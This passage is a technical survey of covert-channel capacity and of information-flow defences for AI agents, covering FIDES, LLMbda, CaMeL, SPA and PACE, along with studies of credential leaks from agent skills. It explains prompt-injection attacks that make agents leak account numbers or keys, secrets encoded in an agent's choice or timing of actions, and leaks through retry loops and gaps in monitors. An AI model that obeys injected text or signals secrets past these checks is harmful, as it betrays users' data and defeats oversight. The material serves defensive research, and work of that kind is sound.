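The same reasoning works for any set of durations t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and so on. The capacity is log<sub>2</sub> x, where x is the largest solution of

x<sup>−t<sub>1</sub></sup> + x<sup>−t<sub>2</sub></sup> + … = 1

A sender who uses the short and long symbols equally often sends one bit every 1.5 units on average, or 0.667 bits per unit. To reach 0.694, the sender must use the short symbol about 62% of the time. The gap between the equal mix and the best one widens as the durations move apart. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) gives the case of durations 1 and 30, where the best sender uses the short symbol about 92% of the time. That yields 0.12 bits per unit, nearly twice the 0.065 from an equal mix. Gligor warns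 that informal estimates generally miss the maximum because they tend to assume that zeros and ones are equally common.

Adding symbols raises the capacity further. If the sender can wait any whole number of units, the equation becomes a geometric series whose solution is x = 2, and the channel carries 1 bit per unit. If the receiver can tell apart delays of 1, 1.1, 1.2 units and so on, the capacity rises to 2.6 bits per unit. A timing channel's capacity therefore depends on the precision of the receiver's clock as well as on the sender.

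The equation also applies to a choice between actions. If an agent takes one of M distinguishable actions every t seconds, the capacity is log<sub>2</sub>(M)/t bits per second. An agent that could request any of 256 pages every two seconds could send 4 bits per second through its choice of page alone.

### Noise and the timed Z-channel

Other programs usually interfere with a covert channel. Moskowitz and colleagues analysed a common form of interference, starting with a processor that serves two queues in turn, one for High's jobs and one for Low's. Each job takes time δ. Low's job finishes after δ if High submits nothing, and after 2δ if Low has to wait for a job from High. Low can read the short delay as 0 and the long one as 1. The two symbols again take 1 and 2 units of time, so without noise the channel carries 0.694 bits per δ.

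Errors can occur if an innocent program with High's clearance also submits jobs. When High stays idle to send a 0, the innocent program may submit a job, and Low then detects the long delay and records a 1. The opposite error cannot happen, because a job from High always causes the long delay. Engineers call a channel with errors in only one direction a Z-channel, because the three possible paths from input to output form a Z on a diagram. Moskowitz and colleagues named the version with unequal delays the timed Z-channel.

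Their other example is a token ring, a network in which computers pass a token around a circle and only the holder of the token may transmit. Suppose the ring has three stations, with low, medium and high clearance, and the policy lets the medium station send messages to the high one but not to the low one. Each step around the ring takes a time t, so the token returns to the low station after 3t if nobody transmits. If the medium station sends a message to the high one, the token takes 6t. The low station cannot read the message, but it can time the token's return, so the medium station can signal to it by sending or withholding permitted messages. Genuine messages from the medium station to the high one add noise to the channel because they delay the token too.

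Let p be the probability that a short signal arrives as a short signal, and q = 1 − p the probability that noise turns it into a long one. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that the capacity is log<sub>2</sub> x, where x is the positive solution of

p q<sup>q/p</sup> x<sup>−t<sub>1</sub></sup> + x<sup>−t<sub>2</sub></sup> = 1

Here t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub> are the short and long delays. Without noise, the factor p q<sup>q/p</sup> equals 1, and the equation is the same as Shannon's. Noise makes the factor smaller, which reduces x. A computer can solve the equation directly, so an analyst doesn't have to search for the best mix of symbols.

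The table applies the formula to the processor example, with 10 milliseconds per job. The last column is the shortest time a 256-bit key could take to pass through at that rate.

| Short signals that noise turns into long ones | Capacity per job time | Capacity per second | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.694 bits | 69 bits | 3.7 seconds |
| 10% | 0.493 bits | 49 bits | 5.2 seconds |
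| 50% | 0.180 bits | 18 bits | 14 seconds |
| 90% | 0.028 bits | 2.8 bits | 92 seconds |

Even when noise spoils nine short signals in ten, the key gets through in about a minute and a half. Noise slows the sender down because the coding must include more repetition, but it does not stop the message. Moskowitz and colleagues found that a sender facing extreme noise should still try the unreliable short signal about 37% of the time.

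Tom Van Vleck, an engineer who worked on the Multics operating system, recalls on the website Multicians telling a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976 that timing channels did not matter because they were too slow, noisy and easily clogged. A few days later, Mullen showed him two programs on a busy Multics machine at MIT. Anything Van Vleck typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later.

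The sending program either read certain pages of a public file or left them alone. The receiving program then read the same pages and timed itself, because pages already in memory arrived faster. Mullen had used only a primitive code, but the signal still ran at the speed of a teletype, with an occasional X in place of a lost letter. Both programs only read a file they were allowed to read. Van Vleck concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel.

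For the same reason, Gligor tells evaluators to ignore noise when estimating a channel's maximum rate. Noise from other programs can cut the rate by up to about 75%, but the load on a machine varies, and an attacker can wait until it is low. The evaluator should measure the fastest suitable operations with only the sender and receiver running.

### How fast is too fast

Evaluators also had to decide which rates to tolerate. In *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, the Defense Department classed any rate above 100 bits per second as high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the department thought a computer should not be called secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device printed it.

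The department considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Every system that handled data at several levels of classification had some slow channels built deep into its design, and slowing them further would often have slowed legitimate users too. Administrators could still monitor faster channels that were impractical to remove. The department therefore advised that systems be able, wherever possible, to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

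The protection these rates give depends on the size of the secret:

| Secret | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact (1 bit) | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| A random four-digit code (13.3 bits) | 0.13 seconds | 13 seconds | 2.2 minutes |
| A random 256-bit key | 2.6 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 43 minutes |
| One megabyte of source code (8 million bits) | 22 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |

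The thresholds make some sense for a large archive, but they are far too loose for a key, which could pass in 43 minutes through a channel too slow for the advice about recording to apply. Millen makes a similar complaint about a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at one bit per second.

These times apply to everything in the agent's context, including a key that it finds in a configuration file or generates itself, but not to a key that stays with a broker. They are short compared with the tasks people now give agents. An agent that works for 24 hours with a channel of 0.1 bits per second could send 8,640 bits, enough for 33 such keys.

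Millen also notes that the 100 bits per second figure came from the teletypes of the time and that the thresholds were guidelines rather than requirements. By 1999, when he was writing, researchers knew of hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second and were nearly impossible to avoid. In one, two processors share a connection to memory, and each can tell from its own delays whether the other is using it.

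Another weakness is that the thresholds apply to one channel at a time. Gligor explains that a sender can use several channels in parallel, and the total rate is then roughly the sum of the individual rates. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second would each count as acceptable, but together they could carry 18 bits per second. The Orange Book did not ask evaluators to consider such combinations.

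The guideline's word for these rates is "bandwidth", which Moskowitz and Kang consider a mistake. In communications engineering, bandwidth is the range of frequencies that a continuous signal occupies. For a signal with bandwidth W and power P in the presence of noise with power N, Shannon's formula for the capacity is

C = W log<sub>2</sub>(1 + P/N)

Two channels with the same bandwidth can therefore have very different capacities, depending on the noise. Covert channels seldom involve continuous signals, so confusing the two terms causes little trouble in practice, but "bandwidth" in the older reports means bits per second.

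### Zero capacity and a short message

Capacity is a long-run rate, which may not matter if the secret is short. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a noiseless channel that keeps slowing down. The sender chooses one of two symbols at each step. The first step takes 1 unit of time, and each later step takes twice as long as the one before. After n steps, the sender has conveyed n bits in 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 units of time. The rate, n/(2<sup>n</sup> − 1), falls towards zero as n grows, so the channel's capacity is zero.

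But the first four bits arrive without error after only 15 units. If a unit is one millisecond, the channel delivers a yes-or-no fact in a millisecond and a four-digit code, which needs 14 bits, in about 16 seconds. A 256-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. Someone who knew only the capacity would judge all three secrets equally safe.

In their other example, the channel carries 100 bits perfectly in the first unit of time and only noise after that, and its capacity is also zero. Gligor calls channels that pass a fixed amount of data and then disappear "transient", and says analysts have to consider them if the amount is large, although the usual calculations cover only channels that last indefinitely.

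Both channels violate noninterference from the first symbol. Therefore, the equivalence Millen found in 1987 between information flow and nonzero capacity cannot hold when capacity is measured as a long-run rate per unit of time.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion to cover such cases, for use alongside capacity. It defines the leak a system will tolerate with three numbers: the length of the message in bits, the time it takes, and its fidelity, meaning the percentage that arrives correctly. A designer might accept a leak of ten bits in a week, for example, but not in a second. The criterion can be stricter for more sensitive data, and a garbled message may be harmless below some level of fidelity. Moskowitz and Kang did not propose values for the three numbers, so designers have to choose their own.

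An agent's behaviour is often closer to these examples than to a steady stream. A task may end after only thirty visible actions, and an average in bits per second is a poor guide to how much those thirty could convey. Counting the distinguishable sequences of actions, as in the earlier calculation for replies, gives a limit that holds for a short task. If the observer can tell apart four possible actions at each step and sees nothing else, thirty actions can carry at most 60 bits.

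### Average leaks and lucky guesses

An average over possible secrets can be similarly misleading. Smith's two programs leak an average of 32.2 and 33 bits of a random 256-bit key, but only the first ever reveals the whole key, which it does one time in eight.

A secret can have high entropy and still be easy to guess. If one value has a probability of one half and the other half is spread over an enormous number of values, the entropy is large, but a single guess succeeds half the time. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, uses the remaining entropy to calculate a minimum probability that a guess is wrong, but this minimum can be far below the true probability. Smith applies it to the program that reveals 5 bits of a random 32-bit number. The inequality guarantees only that the attacker's guess will be wrong at least 81% of the time, although it will actually be right only once in 134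 million attempts.

Smith therefore starts from the guess itself. The vulnerability of a secret, V(S), is the probability of its most likely value, which is also the attacker's chance of guessing it in one try. To express this in bits, he uses a quantity called min-entropy:

H<sub>∞</sub>(S) = log<sub>2</sub>(1/V(S))

After the attacker has seen an output Y, the vulnerability V(S | Y) is the chance that the best guess is correct, averaged over the possible outputs. The same formula converts it into the remaining min-entropy, H<sub>∞</sub>(S | Y), and the leak is the difference:

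leak = H<sub>∞</sub>(S) − H<sub>∞</sub>(S | Y)

Each bit leaked doubles the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. A random 256-bit key starts with 256 bits of min-entropy. The first program leaves about 3 of them, so it leaks about 253. The second leaves 223, so it leaks 33. By this measure the first program is far worse, although it had looked slightly safer.

Calculating capacity would have revealed the same danger. Smith proved that for a deterministic program and a uniformly random secret, his measure equals the program's capacity per run. The first program has a capacity of about 253 bits because capacity is calculated for a sender who can choose the input, and such a sender would mostly choose keys that trigger full disclosure. The misleading figure of 32.2 bits is an average over uniformly random keys. The equality does not extend to programs that involve chance, so an analyst of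 a noisy channel may have to calculate both measures.

Smith acknowledges that no single number can describe every threat. A third program, which always outputs all but the last three bits of the key, leaks almost exactly as much min-entropy as the first. An attacker who can make several guesses would prefer the third program, because eight guesses are enough to find the key. If a wrong guess would set off an alarm, the attacker would prefer the first, because its output shows when it has revealed the whole key and the attacker can guess only then.

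Like Shannon's measure, min-entropy makes the disclosure of a rare diagnosis look tiny. If 1% of people have the condition, full disclosure raises the chance of correctly guessing whether someone has it from 99% to 100%, a leak of about 0.015 bits.

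## Formal guarantees for agents that handle hidden values

Capacity measures how much an agent could send through an open channel. Other researchers try to close channels by design and prove that the design works. They extend the broker's method of giving the agent a placeholder to far more than passwords. An agent can forward an email or pay an invoice using only its name, without the contents ever entering the agent's context.

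### Labels, variables and a check before each call

One such design is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The secrecy label lists who may read it, and the trust label records whether an outsider could have written it. Only people who may read every source may read data that draws on them. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dee may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a text that draws on both. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is also labeled untrusted.

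Any part of a language model's context could have influenced any part of its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined labels of the whole context. After an agent reads one untrusted email, all its later tool calls count as untrusted, which would soon leave it unable to do anything important.

Variables avoid this problem. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's labels with those of the context. If part of the result is more secret or less trusted than the context, FIDES stores that part in separate memory and shows the model only a variable name in its place, leaving the rest visible. The model can put the name in a later tool call. When FIDES prepares that call, it replaces the name with the stored value, which keeps its own labels.

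FIDES then checks the call against a policy, which may contain one or both of two rules. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second allows information to go only to the readers listed on its label. This second rule does not prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because even a hijacked agent cannot send a document directly to anyone not listed. Ordinary code makes the check, so it works whether or not the model detects the attack.

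Suppose a user asks the agent to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service:

1. The model calls the email tool and asks for three messages.
2. FIDES stores the messages and gives the model a variable name.
3. The model asks to send a Slack message to the colleague, with the variable name as its text.
4. FIDES substitutes the emails, checks the policy and sends the message.

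An instruction hidden in one of the emails has no effect on the agent, because the model that chooses the calls never reads it. The instruction still reaches Slack with the rest of the text, where another agent might read it. Without variables, the emails would enter the context and the trust rule would block the message.

### Tasks that need no reading

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls, with the same final response, solves it whatever the stored data contains. Let S(d) be the set of sequences that solve the task when the data is d. The task is data-independent if some sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d.

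Forwarding three emails meets this definition, since the same two calls work for any mailbox. Completing whatever tasks are due today does not, because the agent has to make a payment if the to-do list contains a bill and send an invitation if it contains a meeting. A planner (the part of the agent that chooses its calls) that only passes variables around cannot do this task, however capable its model is, because it cannot see what is on the list.

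That limitation also protects the hidden values. If the planner's view is independent of them, the data-processing inequality implies that its choice of calls reveals nothing about them. But hiding the text of the values does not guarantee this independence. Costa and colleagues show a trace in which the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Variables hide the text of every message, but the agent can see how many items each list contains. One channel returns an empty list and the agent adds Alice there, so the number of hidden messages determines a visible action.

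Some data-independent tasks still require a model to read the data, such as summarising three emails and sending the summary. FIDES gives this work to an isolated model that has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable. The planner sends the summary without reading it. An injected instruction could still make the isolated model write a false or empty summary.

Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in simulated workplaces and services, into these groups:

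| Setting | Planner passes values unread | Isolated model must read them | Calls depend on the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Travel | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

An agent could therefore do most of these tasks without its planner reading the data, but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require choices that depend on the data.

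### Explicit secrecy

When an agent uses a secret to choose its next step, the choice can reveal the secret. FIDES is designed to provide explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference and does not prevent this kind of leak.

To define it, fix the sequence of steps that an agent took in some run. That sequence acts as a function g, which turns the data stored at the start into the data stored at the end. Take two starting states, d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub>, that look the same to the observer, which we can write d<sub>1</sub> ≈ d<sub>2</sub>. Explicit secrecy requires that

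if d<sub>1</sub> ≈ d<sub>2</sub>, then g(d<sub>1</sub>) ≈ g(d<sub>2</sub>)

for every sequence the agent might take. Noninterference would let the agent run afresh from each state and perhaps choose different steps. Explicit secrecy applies the same steps to both states, so it ignores what an observer learns from the choice of steps.

Suppose an agent reads a patient's test result. If the result is positive, it books a specialist, and otherwise it sends a standard thank-you note. Neither the booking nor the note contains the result, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, but anyone who sees which action it took can infer the result. Researchers call this an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can learn from the order of tool calls, and they exclude timing and network packet length from their model.

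They do not enforce noninterference because it would be too restrictive. It would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after calling any tool that might read a secret. For example, an assistant that had opened a confidential calendar could not then look up a train on a public website. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data in phone apps, make the same compromise.

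The compromise is riskier for an agent than for an ordinary app. A developer fixes an app's possible steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. An attacker who steers the agent can ask it to make choices that encode a secret, even if no message contains protected data.

The guarantee also has a narrower basis than the later proofs. Costa and colleagues formally define explicit secrecy and state that their checked loop enforces it, but they do not include a proof. Their definition assumes a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input.

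### Short answers and deliberate releases

Many useful tasks depend on the data. A user might ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can have the isolated model answer yes or no, and let the planner read only that answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

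FIDES labels each answer with its type and ranks the types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a short list to free text. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, which is too little to hold a malicious instruction, so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, but not free text from the same email, influence a payment or a calendar event.

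The number of possible answers also limits how much of a secret they can release, as it does for a broker's replies. Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

Sometimes the user wants to release a secret. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers introduced in 2001, allows deliberate releases only if an attacker cannot influence them. FIDES can enforce a form of this by allowing a call that breaks the secrecy rule only if nothing untrusted influenced the call. For example, if a user asks the agent to send a confidential contract to an outside lawyer, FIDES can treat the release as intentional even though the contract's label does not include the lawyer. If the agent had read an unknown web page first, FIDES would block the message.

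This rule protects against attackers but not against mistakes. The model may misread the user's request and attach the wrong contract, and FIDES would then treat the error as intentional. The rule also doesn't limit the amount released.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI models much weaker than those of late 2026. They chose an attack in which the planted instructions named the tools the agent could use. They corrected the scores by hand because the benchmark sometimes counted an attack as successful when the policy had blocked it.

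Without policy checks, a basic agent using GPT-4o followed 152 injections, and FIDES still followed 21 because nothing stopped its planner from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. With the checks on, no injection that broke the policy succeeded against either agent. The checks provided the security, and the variables let the agent complete more tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using o1 completed when there was no attack.

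| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70% | 48% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Under the same checks, FIDES completed about 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and about 8 points more with GPT-4o. Many of the remaining failures in banking came from tasks that the policy is meant to block, where the user had asked the agent to open a file and follow its instructions.

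The experiment tested resistance to prompt injection. FIDES hid values only because they were untrusted, not because they were confidential, and the experiment did not measure what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of calls.

The zero also depends on the benchmark. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested FIDES with three newer models on WASP, a set of prompt injections in web tasks. With gpt-5.6-luna, 23.8% of attacks in the worst group succeeded against an agent with FIDES, compared with 4.8% against an agent with no defence, and the agent with FIDES completed fewer tasks. The other two models showed the same pattern. FIDES enforces only the labels and policies written for a particular set of tools, so good results with one set may not carry over to another.

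### Proving noninterference for a whole language

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small language for programming agents, designed to track an agent's choices as well as its data. Programs can send a prompt to a model, run code that the model writes, and copy or clear a conversation. Every value carries a label, and so does the program's current position, so anything the program does inside a branch that depends on a secret also counts as secret.

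The motivating example is a flaw in CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues in which a model writes a program from the user's request before it reads any untrusted data. CaMeL tracks how secrets affect the program's variables. If a branch that depends on a bank balance changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. But if the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, and its unchanged value can reveal the balance. Fenton described this type of leak in 1974.

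LLMbda prevents it by stopping the program before a secret-dependent branch can change public state. In one of the paper's examples, the program tells a model to remember that x is false, and then, only if a secret is true, tells it to set x to true. LLMbda halts the program at the second message, because the conversation was public until then and its contents would now depend on the secret.

Garby and colleagues proved a noninterference theorem for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run new code. They wrote and machine-checked the proof in Lean, and the theorems apply directly to the interpreter that runs the agents. The guarantee is probabilistic because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. It is also termination-insensitive, meaning a secret may affect whether the program finishes.

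To see what this allows, let μ(q) be the probability that a run finishes with the visible result q when the secret has one value, and ν(q) the probability when it has another. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the run never finishes. Strict noninterference would require μ and ν to be the same. The theorem guarantees only that there is some set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, with

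μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q

The theorem permits an agent that always reports "done" for one secret but, for another, reports "done" half the time and otherwise stops without a result, because an ω that gives "done" a probability of 1 bounds both distributions. It rules out an agent that always reports "done" for one secret and always reports "failed" for the other, because the probabilities in ω would then have to add up to 2. If the agent always finishes, μ and ν must be equal. In general, if a run fails to finish with probability a for one secret and b for the other, the statistical distance between the visible results, ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|, is at most (a + b)/2.

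LLMbda treats a run that it halts for breaking a policy as one that never finishes. An observer who notices that the agent has stopped can therefore learn up to one bit per run. Repeated runs can leak more. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary retry loop that its monitor does not track, and Garby and colleagues point out that a program could use each blocked or successful attempt to reveal another bit. At that rate, 256 attempts would reveal a 256-bit key.

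They respond by writing the retry loop in LLMbda itself. Their agent rehearses each plan in an invented environment until the plan works, and only then runs it on real data. The agent therefore no longer retries on real data, but a person or a scheduler that restarts it after every failure could recreate that loop outside the agent, where the theorem does not apply.

LLMbda has an explicit command, "endorse", that marks an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement cannot weaken the secrecy guarantee, even if an attacker chooses every untrusted input. They criticise FIDES as harder to audit because, when it lets a short answer through, a reviewer looking at that run cannot tell whether the answer was a harmless release or a leak.

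In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. About two-thirds of the task-attack pairs were easy to resist because the agent's plan never included the tools the attack needed. In both successful runs, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a false one if the user has told the agent to trust the file. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, the agent completed 75% of the tasks, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policy checks on.

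The proof assumes that all data sources are part of the program, but real tools are outside systems with their own behaviour. A developer also has to label the sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. The theorem compares only the final states of runs, so it does not cover how long a run takes.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Any form of noninterference rejects some agents that do what their users want. Suppose Alice authorises an assistant to send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. An outsider can then learn about her calendar by asking, and the assistant is working as intended.

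In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) therefore asks the narrower question of whether prompt injection lets an attacker learn anything the task would not have revealed anyway.

The comparison uses an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan as the real agent, under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if, for any two secrets an attacker can tell apart by watching it, some input would also let the attacker tell them apart by watching the reference agent.

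In Dongol's example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. An attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number, and the model follows it. The reference agent never fetches anything, so it reveals nothing to the attacker. The real agent reveals the account number and therefore fails the test. If the monitor instead withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email, the model may still request the page, but the monitor silently blocks the request and the agent passes.

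Dongol proved a general version of this result, the fence theorem, and checked it by computer. Every plan is relatively secure if, by the first untrusted read, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call. The withdrawal has to come this early because an agent that reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its messaging tool leaves a gap in which the model can send the secret.

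The fence can block legitimate tasks. An agent that must reply to an email after reading it, for example, needs the tool that the monitor has withdrawn. Relative security does not measure this loss, since the reference agent loses the tool too. Even a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy the definition, so a developer has to test usefulness separately.

The basic definition also allows some large leaks. Suppose the reference agent lets an outsider guess a secret code and answers only whether the guess is right. The outsider could tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them. The real agent therefore counts as secure even if an injection makes it send the entire code, although the intended task would have let the outsider test only one guess at a time. Dongol gives a stricter, uniform definition that excludes this case by requiring that the outsider's input to the reference agent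 not depend on the secrets. The fence theorem also holds under the stricter definition.

Relative security rules out some implicit flows that explicit secrecy allows. In one of Dongol's cases, an injection makes the agent send either 0 or 1 depending on the user's private notes. Both numbers are public constants, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, but it violates relative security.

Whether an agent counts as secure can still depend on whether the attacker can time its messages. Suppose Alice approves the exact text of each reply before the agent may send it, and an injection makes the agent try to send a private value instead. The monitor allows the attempt only if the value equals the approved reply. The same reply arrives either way, so an attacker who sees only the messages and their order learns nothing. But the reply arrives one step earlier if the value matches it, so an attacker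 who can time the reply learns whether the two are equal.

The fence theorem covers an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. It compares only runs that send the same number of visible messages between one untrusted read and the next, so it can miss a secret that changes that number. The theorem assumes that each injection makes only one call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule that does not depend on the secrets. It also assumes that every call passes through the monitor and that the attacker does not see refusals. A tool may report only whether the monitor allowed the call, which excludes a search engine run by an attacker.

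The largest restriction is that someone must fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. An agent like Codex has no such plan, because its model chooses each call after reading the last result. Dongol excludes such agents because there is no reference agent to compare them with, so the theorem would normally not cover the developer's coding agent with its brokered translation key.

### Values kept for a later task

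An agent with memory can read something harmful one day and act on it another. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and save its details. An attacker has changed the account number on the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The agent can make the right sequence of calls and still send the money to the attacker.

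The SPA system asks a model for a complete plan at the start of each request, before any tool runs. The model never sees tool results or stored values, only a description of each stored item, such as "invoice details", supplied by an earlier plan. If the new plan needs the item, SPA fetches the value while carrying out the plan and restores the labels it had when SPA saved it. An account number saved as untrusted on Monday is therefore still untrusted on Tuesday, and a payment tool that requires trusted input will not accept it.

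Plans use a language with only six kinds of step, so SPA can check every possible path before the plan runs. A step inside a branch inherits the labels of the branch's condition. If an agent books a specialist only when a confidential test result is positive, SPA treats the booking itself as confidential and rejects the plan if the booking tool is not cleared for that information. FIDES would miss this implicit flow.

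SPA checks both sides of a branch before the plan runs, including the side the agent will not take, which avoids the flaw in CaMeL. The check uses the plan's labels, not the stored values, so rejecting a plan does not leak a bit of information about those values, as blocking a call can. A plan can still fail partway through if a tool breaks or a value has the wrong format, and those failures may depend on the data.

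Girrens and Wang tested this method but did not prove a theorem about it. On AgentDojo, using gpt-5.4-nano, the label checks reduced the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero. When there was no attack, they also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. On a version that split each task across several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from plans that used untrusted information in a sensitive call, which many legitimate tasks require.

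The experiments did not test the memory very hard. Even when Girrens and Wang let the planner read stored values directly, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, and they acknowledge that the benchmark's attack is a weak test of delayed injections. SPA relies on a trusted user, correct labels and correct policies for each tool, and it does not address side channels in the underlying system.

### Inspecting a tool before its use

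All these systems check an agent's plan or its calls. Li and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the simpler approach of inspecting each tool once and letting agents freely use the ones approved as safe cannot work.

For example, a skill for sending email might consist of code that sends whatever text the model supplies and written instructions that tell the model how to compose the text. A safe version and a harmful version can have the same code and interface. The safe version's instructions describe a fixed template, while the harmful version's instructions tell the model to copy a password from its context.

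The theorem applies when inspection produces the same result for a safe version of a tool and a leaking version, and the leaking version does leak in some situation. An inspector who never approves a leaking tool must then keep both versions under supervision. The same result leads to the same decision, so approving the safe version would also mean approving the leaking one.

The result therefore depends on its first condition, that the inspector cannot tell the versions apart. In the email example, an inspector who reads only the code cannot do so, because the harmful part is in the instructions. An inspector who also reads the instructions may be able to, and the theorem then does not apply. But an attacker may be able to reword the instructions so that their effect changes without the inspector detecting it.

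Li and colleagues conclude that the check should run immediately before each call, when the actual message, the user's request and the record of what the agent has read are all available. Their system, PACE, searches the record for a path from protected or untrusted data to a harmful effect, and checks whether the user's request authorised that effect. In a small test with attacks that adapted to the defence, an undefended agent failed on 21 of 30 targets and PACE failed on none.

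The proofs about PACE cover only the paths it records and the effects listed in its tool descriptions. PACE can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. Unlike the version in the proofs, the tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked, which loses the guarantee for that path. Li and colleagues do not claim noninterference for either version, and they note that an observer who sees PACE refuse a call may learn something from the refusal.

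## How secrets escape from agents that hold them

The designs in the previous section depend on someone labeling the data and checking every tool call. Many agents have neither protection, and their keys and passwords sit in ordinary files and settings that the agent or its add-ons can read. Several studies from 2026 traced where such secrets go, and public records describe a few leaks from widely used assistants. These studies and records are a baseline for judging how much an operator gains by moving secrets to a broker.

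### Keys that add-ons print

On many platforms, the scripts in an agent's add-on skills run on the user's computer and can read whatever the agent's process can read, including any keys stored there.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often this goes wrong. They recorded all 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, in February 2026 and drew a random tenth of them, 17,022 skills. They then narrowed the sample in four steps:

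1. A keyword search for terms related to credentials left 8,679 skills.
2. An analysis of the code and instructions, looking for places where a skill might send, log or store a credential, left 3,156.
3. They ran each of these in a container with fake credentials that carried unique markers. Each skill had three normal runs and three in which the material it read contained a prompt injection. This left 1,427 with suspicious behavior.
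4. Three researchers compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They judged that 907 used credentials as described and that 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked them.

They classed 83 of the 520 as malicious. One offered weather forecasts but also sent the user's credential file to an outside address. The other 437 were carelessly written and contained 1,371 separate flaws. In 1,007 of these, the code exposed a secret through its output, mostly in debugging messages that the developer had forgotten to remove.

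Agent software captures what a script prints and adds it to the model's context, so a script that prints a key by mistake also gives it to the model. Anyone who can question or steer the agent may then be able to extract the key. The same mistake is minor in an ordinary program, because the developer sees the key on their own screen.

Another 249 flaws were keys and passwords written directly into the skill's files, where anyone who downloaded the skill could read them. About 72% of these cases had signs of AI assistance in the project's history, which Chen and colleagues interpret as evidence that AI coding tools spread this bad habit. The figure supports that interpretation only if it exceeds the share of AI-assisted skills in the whole sample, which may be just as high. Deleting a key from a file doesn't cancel it, and after developers removed their keys, the same keys remained in more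 than 50 independent copies of the projects.

The 3.1% figure may overstate or understate how often skills leak secrets. Chen and colleagues count any exposure that the skill's stated purpose does not require, even if no outsider receives the secret. In 394 of the 520 skills the secret appeared in printed output, while only 68 sent it to an attacker's server. Of the careless skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three normal runs and were counted only because of the injections. The study could also have missed leaks, because the code analysis could not follow a secret once a script copied it to another variable, and a malicious skill that stayed dormant during a two-minute test would have passed.

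Reading the code alone would have missed most of the leaks, because about 76% arose from the instructions and the code together. In Li and colleagues' example, the harmful part of the email skill is in its instructions.

### Logs that keep what the reply removes

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw, in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. Agents of this type run continuously on a user's computer, with lasting access to files, credentials and outside services. A central program called the gateway carries out the model's tool calls.

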